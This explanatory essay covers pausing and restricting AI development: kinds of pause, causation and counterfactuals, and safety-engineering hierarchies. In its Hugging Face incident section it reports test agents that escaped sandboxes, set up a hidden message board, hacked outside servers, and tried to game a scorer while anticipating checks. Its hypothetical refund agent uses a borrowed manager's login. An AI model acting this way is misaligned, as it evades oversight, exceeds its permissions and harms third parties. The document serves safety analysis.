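# Pausing or Restricting AI Development as a Safety Measure

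## What does it mean to pause or restrict the development of an AI system?

An AI pause is a temporary stop to a specified part of AI development, with a date or condition for resuming. It is one of several measures that lower risk by limiting what developers build or how fast they build it, rather than by adding safeguards to a finished system. A pause can cover a single product or all of the most advanced work in the field. A field-wide pause usually targets frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

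The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter now has more than 31,000 signatories, but the labs kept training. Critics called the request impractical because any lab that stopped would fall behind the others. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had a different objection. He recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so nobody could say what the extra time was for. By the summer of 2026, support for a slowdown had spread from skeptics, academics and local opponents of data centers to people inside the AI companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's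 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, though The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for the means to slow development and did not ask for a pause. OpenAI paused frontier training in August, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

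The 2023 signatories wanted governments to impose a "moratorium" if the labs would not stop by themselves, but in American politics an "AI moratorium" can also mean a ban on state AI laws, which removes limits on developers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei on a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation without putting a federal law in its place. Lotz describes a continuing argument in Washington over federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

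### Where work can stop

Suppose a software vendor sells online shops an agent, meaning an AI model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer. The agent reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to $50. Larger refunds go to a manager. The vendor did not train the model but rents it from a large developer. This arrangement is common enough that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses a customer-service chatbot of this kind to illustrate deployment. During a trial, testers find that the agent has paid out $400 using a manager's login it found in an old support ticket. Suppose also that the cause is the model's training, which rewarded finishing tasks and so strengthened a tendency to get around obstacles.

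The earliest point to stop is the decision to start a new model, when the developer commits money, chips and staff to it. Stopping here means the model is never created, so nobody can misuse or steal it. It also means deciding on very little evidence, because there is no model to test. In the invented case, no one has yet seen a borrowed login. Anthropic's delay came at this point, when the company moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

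In pretraining, the initial training stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and the training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Pretraining produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Stopping here prevents the model from gaining the general abilities that all later development depends on. Without them, the refund agent could not read a complaint or recognize that a string of characters in an old ticket was a login.

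A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Proposals for pauses often refer to training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capabilities can only be tested afterward. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not specify how to measure power. A compute limit is one way to set such a threshold numerically.

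After pretraining, the developer refines the base model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Pausing at this stage prevents the skills and tendencies that this training would have produced, including the tendency that led to the $400 refund in our example, but the developer still has the base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computation while a model is in use, and less from making models bigger. A rule that stopped only very large pretraining runs would still allow developers to improve models in these other ways.

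The next stage is use inside the company, which outsiders tend to overlook. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. According to the paper, a model or an employee may sabotage the company's research during this period, insiders may use the model for their own attacks, and someone (or the model itself) may copy the weights outside the company. A stop before internal use prevents these harms, which can happen before a stop at release takes effect. The model behind the refund agent may also be reviewing code for its developer with access to the training systems, where a tendency to use other people's logins matters much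 more than it does in a shop.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) defines it as deployment within the company that develops the system, and much of the literature takes this to cover only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab, whether or not the public can also use it. Under the narrower definition, a pause on internal use would stop applying to a model once it was released, even if the lab were still using it to develop its successor.

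At release, the developer makes the model available to customers or the public. Stopping at this stage keeps the refund agent away from shops and from outsiders who would use it for fraud. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, an incident listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The vendor can also decide not to release its agent, but this has a smaller effect because the developer's model, with the same tendency, will keep running in other firms' products.

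In practice the stages overlap. Developers keep retraining models after release, so an order to "stop training" has to specify whether it covers updates to a model already in use. The fix for the refund agent may be another round of reinforcement learning, which a blanket stop would block.

### Kinds of measure

Any pause or restriction has to specify what stops, who stops it, how long the stop lasts, and what ends it. The answers for the refund agent might look like this, with an engineering control and a withdrawal added for comparison.

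| Measure | What stops | Who acts | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Further training of the model to act as an agent | The developer | Six weeks at least | The date, provided the model leaves other people's logins alone in tests |
| Restriction | Agents that can move money; work on other agents goes on | The vendor or a regulator | No set term | A change in the rule |
| Cancellation | The refund agent as a product | The vendor | For good | Nothing planned |
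| Pacing | Nothing outright; each new permission waits its turn | The vendor and the developer | A month or so per step | A passed safety review, at each step |
| Engineering control | Only the forbidden refunds | The vendor | As long as the agent runs | Retirement of the agent |
| Withdrawal | Use by shops that already have the agent | The vendor or the developer | Until repair, or for good | A repaired version, if one comes |

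A pause does not fix a fault in a system by itself. If the developer waits six weeks and nobody looks for the cause, training resumes with the fault intact. This was the basis of Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter. He has since changed his mind about slowing down, partly because he thinks current models give researchers much more to study.

A restriction lets the vendor keep part of the product, such as an agent that tracks parcels but cannot handle money. Restrictions can be based on a system's size, purpose or capability. Lotz reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a capability restriction in November 2026, with evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

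Cancelling an AI agent removes both its harms and the service it provides. Cancellation can also apply to only one stage, such as general release. Delaney and colleagues note that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had no plan to make the model generally available, but it kept using the model and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

Pacing lets capability grow only as fast as safety work can keep up. The vendor might raise the refund limit from $50 to $100 after a month of clean tests, and raise it again after another. Anthropic waits 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

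These categories overlap. The 2023 proposal was a pause because it was temporary, and a restriction because it allowed work on systems no more powerful than GPT-4 to continue. The signatories wrote that they did not want to halt AI development in general. They called for a pause of at least six months, during which shared safety protocols would be written, but gave no test for deciding whether training could resume. The Future of Life Institute's later Statement on Superintelligence (2025) calls for a ban with no set end date, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Anthropic's delay has an end date in January, but the company will extend it if safety progress falls short.

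Who pauses matters as much as what they pause. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, separates restraint that one actor can exercise alone (a unilateral pause) from restraint that several exercise through an agreement or under a regulator (a coordinated pause). A company with a lead can "burn" it, in his phrase, by spending the time on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race and fall behind, but the remaining companies will go on creating the risk. On a smaller scale, if the refund vendor pauses alone, the shops may buy a rival's agent built on the same model.

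What a company says about pausing can be a poor guide to what it is doing. In his September essay, Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting model training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but also announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. That delay is a narrow pause under the definitions used here. It binds one company at one stage, and smaller research runs continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Amodei is presumably rejecting a general stop. thezvi takes him to mean a stop by Anthropic or the United States without China, and complains that he never says whether he would want one that included everybody.

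### Controls and withdrawal

An engineering control lowers the risk a system poses while leaving the system in place. The vendor could strip logins out of old tickets, or rebuild the refund tool so that it rejects any payment above $50 unless a manager approves it on a separate device. It could also add a filter, which is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks disallowed content. The vendor can make these changes in days, and the shops keep their agent. But the tendency remains in the model and may appear wherever the vendor did not think to put a barrier, so developers layer several safeguards. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current techniques reduce failure rates but are not reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. Controls and pauses often go together because engineers need time to build the controls.

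Withdrawal acts on a system that people already use. In the refund agent's case, the $400 is already gone, and a shop that has let its complaints staff go must now find new staff. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can easily withdraw it by cutting off access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable under export controls for several weeks after release in 2026, before access returned. Open-weight models cannot be recalled, because anyone may download their weights and keep a copy. Whoever holds a copy can also more easily remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. If the refund agent's model were open-weight, its developer could not stop people from using it after release.

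## When is not building a system a real option, and when a trivial counterfactual?

The shop would still have its $400 if the vendor had never built the refund agent. This claim is a trivial counterfactual. It is true of every harm the agent could do, whether the cause is the model's training, a dishonest customer or the shop's careless filing of logins, so it doesn't help the vendor choose between a six-week pause, a stricter refund tool and no agent at all. A preventive option is a specific act that a named decision-maker could have taken before the harm and that would have made the harm less likely. "Don't build it" can be either one, depending on whether the speaker says who should have decided not to build what, and when.

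### Causes and background conditions

Trivial counterfactuals pass the but-for test in law, which counts an event as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts use this test to decide whether a defendant's act was a cause in fact, then apply a second requirement, which lawyers often call proximate cause. They need the second requirement because the first excludes so little. A burglar's birth is a but-for cause of the burglary, and so is his parents' first meeting. Open Casebook's *Causation*, a teaching text on criminal law, explains proximate cause as a judgment about whether a cause is near enough in time and space for blame to seem fair, though its editors concede that this wording leaves plenty of room for argument.

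The but-for test can also exclude too much. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have done it alone, then neither fire is a but-for cause. Similarly, an AI developer can say that a rival would have released an equally dangerous model the same month. *Causation in the law*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that critics have attacked the test both for including too much and for excluding too much, and that many of them have concluded that causation should play only a minimal role in deciding who is legally responsible.

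H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré were less pessimistic. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they argued that courts rely on distinctions people already make in everyday life. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they were most concerned with which of the factors necessary for an effect count as causes for legal responsibility. They thought that abnormal events and deliberate human acts stand out as causes. A house fire needs oxygen, but investigators name the dropped cigarette as the cause because oxygen is always there. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out of an experiment, an oxygen leak is abnormal, so it counts as the cause if a fire starts.

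Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe took this further in "Cause and Norm" (2009). In one case they discuss, a receptionist keeps a supply of pens that administrative staff may take, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. Both acts were necessary for the shortage, yet people mostly say the professor caused it. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people look for the factor worth changing, and that it is usually better to change behavior that breaks a rule than behavior that is permitted.

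Their account helps explain why people disagree about AI. A company that trains a model in breach of its own safety policy resembles the professor. If everyone in the industry trains such models and no rule forbids it, the same company resembles the assistant, and people focus instead on whatever went wrong afterward. The physical facts are the same in both cases, so the judgment that building the model was "only a background condition" may reflect the industry's current habits more than anything about the accident.

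James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a standard that depends less on habit. On his interventionist theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, under suitable background conditions. The intervention must change X without changing Y by another route, just as a drug trial must separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the attention patients get with it. The intervention must also be definite. Woodward considers the claim that being a woman causes an applicant to suffer discrimination in hiring. He finds it unclear until someone specifies whether the intervention changes the applicant's sex or the employer's belief about it, because the two experiments could have different results.

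"If the model had not existed" is unclear in the same way. The developer might have spent its chips on another model, kept using the old one, or trained the same model a year later, each with different consequences. Even a clear counterfactual can be useless to the person who has to act. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites research on automated decisions which found that counterfactual explanations do not necessarily correspond to anything a person can do.

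### Two legal practices that pull apart

In American product liability law, not making a product usually doesn't count as an alternative. Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, treats a product's design as defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and not using that design made the product not reasonably safe. Someone injured by a ladder therefore has to show that a safer ladder could have been designed, and can't rely on the argument that ladders shouldn't be made.

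Courts have disagreed about how strict to be. In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983), a man dived into an above-ground pool with a slippery vinyl bottom and hit his head. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a jury could find such a pool defective even if nobody knew a better way to make one, because its risks might outweigh its usefulness. The state's legislature narrowed that rule four years later. The Restatement's commentary makes a narrow exception for dangerous and nearly worthless designs, such as an exploding prank cigar.

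The most direct clash over whether not selling a product counts as a real option came in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), a case about a generic painkiller. Federal law barred the manufacturer from changing the drug's composition or label, and a jury had found the drug unreasonably dangerous under state law. A federal appeals court saw no conflict because the company could obey both laws by not selling the drug. The US Supreme Court rejected this "stop-selling" argument. The majority reasoned that if leaving the market always counted as compliance, federal and state duties could almost never conflict. The ruling concerns when federal law displaces state law, so it does not settle what makes a design defective. It does show why judges are wary of an option that is always available in principle, because allowing it can make other rules meaningless.

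Environmental review in the United States starts from the opposite assumption. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency that plans a major project has to study the alternatives, and by long practice one of them is "no action". From 1978, government-wide rules required agencies to include it. The White House council that wrote those rules withdrew them in 2025, so the practice now rests on agencies' own procedures and the statute. Congress amended the statute in 2023 to mention the negative environmental effects of not carrying out the project "in the case of a no action alternative". That wording implies that agencies will consider no action more than it requires them to. The same amendment calls for alternatives that are feasible and meet the proposal's purpose, and doing nothing rarely meets that purpose. An agency can also study the no-action alternative and still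 approve the project.

These practices differ mostly in timing and purpose. A product liability court decides whether a manufacturer should pay for harm from a product people have already bought. An environmental agency reviews a project before construction begins, when not building is still an option. A developer about to train a frontier model is in the agency's position. Someone writing an accident report a year later is closer to the court's position, but if the report is meant to prevent the next accident, it should also cover the decision to train the model.

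### Five tests

The legal and philosophical material supports five tests for telling a preventive option from a trivial counterfactual. None of the courts or authors discussed here proposes all five together, and each test is open to objection.

Not building a system is a real option only if a named decision-maker has the power to stop it. The best legal support for this condition is *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), a case about pollution from Mexican trucks on American roads. The Supreme Court held that a but-for connection was not enough to make a safety agency responsible for that pollution, because the agency had no authority to keep the trucks out. Dobbe supports the same idea from engineering, following Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, in advising designers to draw a system's boundary to include the conditions they have some control over. The objection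 is that power can be missing because nobody has created it. If no one today can halt frontier training worldwide, that may be a reason to set up a body that could, and it doesn't prove that halting is unrealistic.

For not building a system to count as a real option, there must have been grounds for stopping before the harm occurred. The Restatement limits liability for design to foreseeable risks, and Dobbe warns of hindsight bias, in which investigators focus on what an operator did wrong and forget what made sense at the time. But a strict version of this test would reward developers for not looking, because a company that never reads its logs has no warnings. The grounds therefore have to include what a reasonable check would have found, and people will disagree about which checks were reasonable.

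The option of not building a system needs a specified scope and end, as any pause does. Woodward's requirement that an intervention be definite supports this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clear example. A research model that could work on its own for very long periods got around the barriers of its test environment to publish a result on a public website. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures it had seen, and then restored access to a limited group. A permanent ban has no end to specify but may still be the right choice, and someone proposing one should say that it is permanent and what it covers.

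Not building a system is a real option only if the outcome is still better after others respond. Woodward's definition allows an analyst to hold other factors fixed, which is the right way to find out whether X matters to Y, but a decision-maker can't hold rivals, customers or employees fixed. If a competitor fills the gap with something worse, stopping has achieved little. However, every developer can use "someone else will do it" as an excuse at the same time, and the people who make that forecast usually want to continue.

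Finally, anyone evaluating a decision to stop has to state the comparator, meaning the course of action that stopping would replace. Both legal practices depend on a comparator, though they choose it differently. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and anyone who compares a halt with a careful release has to weigh those losses. Whoever picks the comparator can determine the result, because nearly any pause looks good compared with reckless development and wasteful compared with flawless engineering.

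### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release, and the research model was mainly responsible.

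There had been warnings since May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. The notes grew into an unauthorized message board. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed both behaviors. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4 heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. OpenAI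 resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

On July 8 agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. It was pointless even for that purpose, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They held back from using it because they expected a second check, which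 OpenAI had never switched on.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 20, after another alarm, OpenAI's staff linked the breach to their own agents and blocked ExploitGym from running.

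Three counterfactuals about this incident sound similar in conversation. The table puts each through the five tests.

| Test | No such models | This evaluation held until isolation was checked | Better isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop or change | OpenAI, for its own models only | OpenAI's responders, and whoever approved the restart | OpenAI's infrastructure and security staff |
| Grounds beforehand | General worries at first; specific ones from May | The June 27 alarm and the July 5 discovery | The same |
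| Scope and end | None, until someone says which models | One evaluation, until it passes a stated check | A list of changes to the test environment |
| Difference after others respond | Certain for this breach, doubtful for similar ones elsewhere | Likely, if the check was thorough | Uncertain; agents got past the July repairs within days |
| Comparator | Usually missing | Restarting on July 7 | Restarting with only the repairs made by July 7 |

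As stated, "no such models" is a trivial counterfactual, because it would have prevented the breach by preventing everything the models did, good or bad. It is also unclear which models it covers. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both admitted in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, so a rule covering only OpenAI's research model would not have solved the wider problem.

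The claim is stronger when it is specific. OpenAI trained the research model partly to be more persistent and better at working with other agents, and those traits mattered in the July incident. The company could have decided not to train for them until it had a way to keep agents inside their tasks. That restriction would have had a decision-maker, a scope and a condition for ending, but OpenAI may have lacked grounds for it at the time. It later found that serious forms of unauthorized communication had increased during one of the training runs behind the model, but only by reviewing records after the incident. Whether the option was real in June depends on whether a careful developer would have looked by then. Given what the internal team had seen in late May, there is a fairly strong case that OpenAI should have.

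The warnings cannot all be attributed to this one model, though. OpenAI was training several research models in May and June, and its report links the internal-only model to one step of the June 26 compromise but does not say which model was involved in each of the May events. The warnings had a test environment in common, where agents from separate runs could reach the same service. That is weak evidence for cancelling a particular model and much better evidence for stopping work in that environment. On July 19, a different OpenAI model in a separate test found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control, which supports this reading.

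Pausing the evaluation passes the tests most easily. The staff on call on June 27 considered stopping the run and decided against it, so someone certainly had that option. By July 5 OpenAI had evidence of a serious compromise, and the decision to restart two days later was the human decision closest to the breach. A pause would have had a downside, since OpenAI uses these evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But it would have delayed only one set of evaluations, and no rival could have caused the same breach by running OpenAI's evaluation in its place.

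On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The information that would have justified a hold was scattered. The team that noticed the agents' behavior in May was not the team handling the outage in July, and the leaders responsible for the response did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Under its new default for the most severe alarms, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

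How much a hold would have achieved depends on the check that ended it. A quick check might have missed the problem. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but less than two days later agents got through by a route that OpenAI did not know about. A hold that ended after those failed attempts would have delayed the breach by a few days at most.

A better condition would have been to allow no restart until OpenAI turned on its monitors for these evaluations. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate warrants some caution, because OpenAI improved the monitors knowing what the agents had done, and Wijk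 and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims. Even so, the condition would have been easy to meet and to verify.

OpenAI could have chosen an even narrower restriction by leaving out the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, until somebody had checked them. Those tasks account for 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, and the people who built the evaluation had said that some tasks might be impossible. Leaving them out would have lost OpenAI some information, because a new ability would first show up on a task no model has solved.

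Better isolation was also a real option, and OpenAI tried it. The repairs of July 5 and 6 were isolation measures, but the agents got around them almost as soon as testing resumed. OpenAI has since added separate layers of network controls and stronger barriers around each sandbox, which might well have stopped the July attack. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Isolation can also make agents less useful, since OpenAI had connected the sandboxes to the shared service because agents needed software for their tasks. The sensible course was a hold that would end only once isolation and monitoring were in place.

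### The decision to build as a blind spot

People who oppose building frontier models may object that critics dismiss "don't build it" as trivial because it is unwelcome, and that asking for a scope, an end and a comparator is a way to avoid the argument through procedural demands. They have a point. If people identify causes by looking for what is abnormal, then in an industry where everyone builds, the decision to build will look like a background condition, as oxygen does in a fire, no matter how dangerous building is.

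People accept engineers' counterfactuals more readily, although "the breach would not have happened if the sandbox had been perfect" is as trivial as "the breach would not have happened without the model". Investigators turn the sandbox counterfactual into a preventive option by asking which barrier failed, who could have strengthened it and what that would have cost. They should ask the same kind of questions about the decision to build before anyone rejects not building as an option. If it is still rejected, the reason will at least be on record.

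Incident analysis rarely reaches the decision to build a system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools an agent can use, and cognitive errors by the agent itself. The scheme helps explain why an agent went wrong. It has no category for the decision to build the agent, although the aviation scheme the paper cites as a model includes a level for organizational influences. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 real cases to identify six ways in which AI does harm, and traces each through a "chain of harm" from deployment to injury. Such a chain leaves out whatever a company decided before deployment, and would leave out most of what happened inside OpenAI in May and June.

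Hoffmann writes that prohibiting development and deployment can be effective when a system's purpose is itself harmful, as with apps that generate fake nude images of real people. She argues that harms from errors, misuse or poor oversight call for other remedies. The Hugging Face incident does not fit neatly into either category. Nobody designed the research model to attack outside companies, but OpenAI trained it for persistence and then switched off safeguards to see how well it could hack.

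Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that investigators who look for a chain of events tend to isolate technical faults and operator errors, and so miss the wider conditions that could inform prevention. One of his examples is SyRI, a Dutch government system that used risk profiles to look for welfare fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the system and the legislation behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court objected to the legal basis for profiling people this way, so lower error rates would not have resolved its objection.

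The investigations of the July incident similarly did not cover whether OpenAI should have trained a model like this one in the first place. OpenAI's plan of action covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but not that decision. The company does say elsewhere that it will pace capabilities when safeguards fall behind, and it paused some of its training. Wijk and colleagues explain very well why agents joined the attack, but say little about who should have stopped the run, because their investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13 and excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

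METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to interview staff, run the models themselves and, for the most thorough work, carry out ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. An ablation test is an intervention in Woodward's sense. It would measure what the model would have done without a certain kind of training, which investigators could otherwise only guess. The interviews matter because only the people who approved the model and restarted the evaluation can say what they knew and whether anyone proposed waiting.

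## How do safety standards rank not building against engineering controls?

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls, with removing the hazard at the top and protective clothing at the bottom. Before designing a guard or buying a mask, an employer should ask whether the hazard has to be there at all. Investigators of AI incidents seldom ask the similar question of whether a company should have built the system. The hierarchy offers an argument for halting AI development, since a system that nobody builds can do no harm. However, safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard and keep the product, which weakens the argument.

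### The five ranks

The best-known ranking comes from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. Suppose a print shop uses solvent-based inks that give off harmful fumes. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, so the shop would switch to a process that needs no solvent or give up that kind of printing. Substitution replaces the source with something safer; NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives the example of plant-based ink. Engineering controls, such as a ventilation hood, keep the fumes away from the workers. Administrative controls change how people work, for instance by rotating staff so that nobody spends all day at the press. Personal protective equipment, here respirators, comes last.

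NIOSH prefers the top three ranks because they require little effort from the people they protect. A respirator works only if it fits, has a fresh filter and stays on the worker's face. Job rotation can fail when somebody calls in sick. A ventilation hood needs power and maintenance, but the print workers don't have to remember anything. If there is no solvent in the building, they are safe from it even if the fan breaks and nobody wears a respirator.

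*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) expresses the same logic as a formula: Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact, so the formula can't be used for calculation. In the paper's example, a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from towns, and reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. If there were no hazard, exposure and vulnerability wouldn't matter, but otherwise someone has to keep both low for as long as the plant runs.

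Elimination and substitution are cheapest while a process is still being designed, and NIOSH warns that they can be the hardest measures to add to an existing one. For AI, this favors deciding before pretraining whether to build a model, although that is also when a developer knows least about what the model will do. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, advises employers in *Hazard Prevention and Control* to consider how feasible and permanent a control is as well as how effective, so rank alone does not determine the choice.

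### Designing the hazard out

Chemical engineers learned a similar lesson from Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant held a large quantity of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, because only a small part of it reacted on each pass and the rest was recycled. Kletz argued in "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" (1978) that engineers spent too much effort on containing dangerous materials and too little on finding ways to use less of them. His approach, known as inherently safer design, is to hold smaller quantities, choose safer materials, run processes under milder conditions and keep plants simple.

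The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, became Kletz's standard example. The gas that killed thousands of people there was methyl isocyanate, an intermediate in making a pesticide. Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. The plant had engineering controls, but its operators had shut down the refrigeration unit meant to keep the chemical cold, and the flare meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service.

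ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which advises writers of product standards on safety, has a shorter ranking called the three-step method. Designers first make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and finally tell users about the remaining risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the steps come in this order because safety that comes from the product's own characteristics is likely to last, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or a user can bypass it, and people may ignore a warning.

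Both approaches start from a product somebody wants to make. Kletz wanted factories to keep making nylon and pesticides, but with less material in the tanks that could leak, and the print shop that uses plant-based inks can keep printing. Elimination therefore means not building the product only when nobody can separate the hazard from it.

### Where standards name stopping as an option

General risk management standards do include stopping an activity as an option. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guidance for any kind of organization, lists seven ways to treat a risk, including "avoiding the risk by deciding not to start or continue with the activity" that creates it. This wording is from the 2018 edition, which Ziosi and colleagues were still using in April 2026. Unlike the hierarchy of controls, the list has no order of preference, and it also includes buying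 insurance and even taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. A company can therefore follow ISO 31000 without ever choosing to avoid a risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) went further in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023). NIST advises pausing both development and deployment when an AI system presents unacceptable risk, such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. Both "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". The phrase "in a safe manner" matters for systems already in use, because customers such as the refund agent's shops may depend on them.

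The provision has little force because the framework is voluntary and NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. A developer can therefore comply by concluding that its risks are acceptable. The wording is from version 1.0. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision, but the changes it listed concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change, and do not affect when to stop.

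### Britain's tolerability limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has put numbers on the level of risk at which an activity should stop. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. In the top region, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and HSE would rule the activity out unless its operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle region, people may tolerate the risk if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the bottom region, the risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators rarely ask for more. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the document widely.

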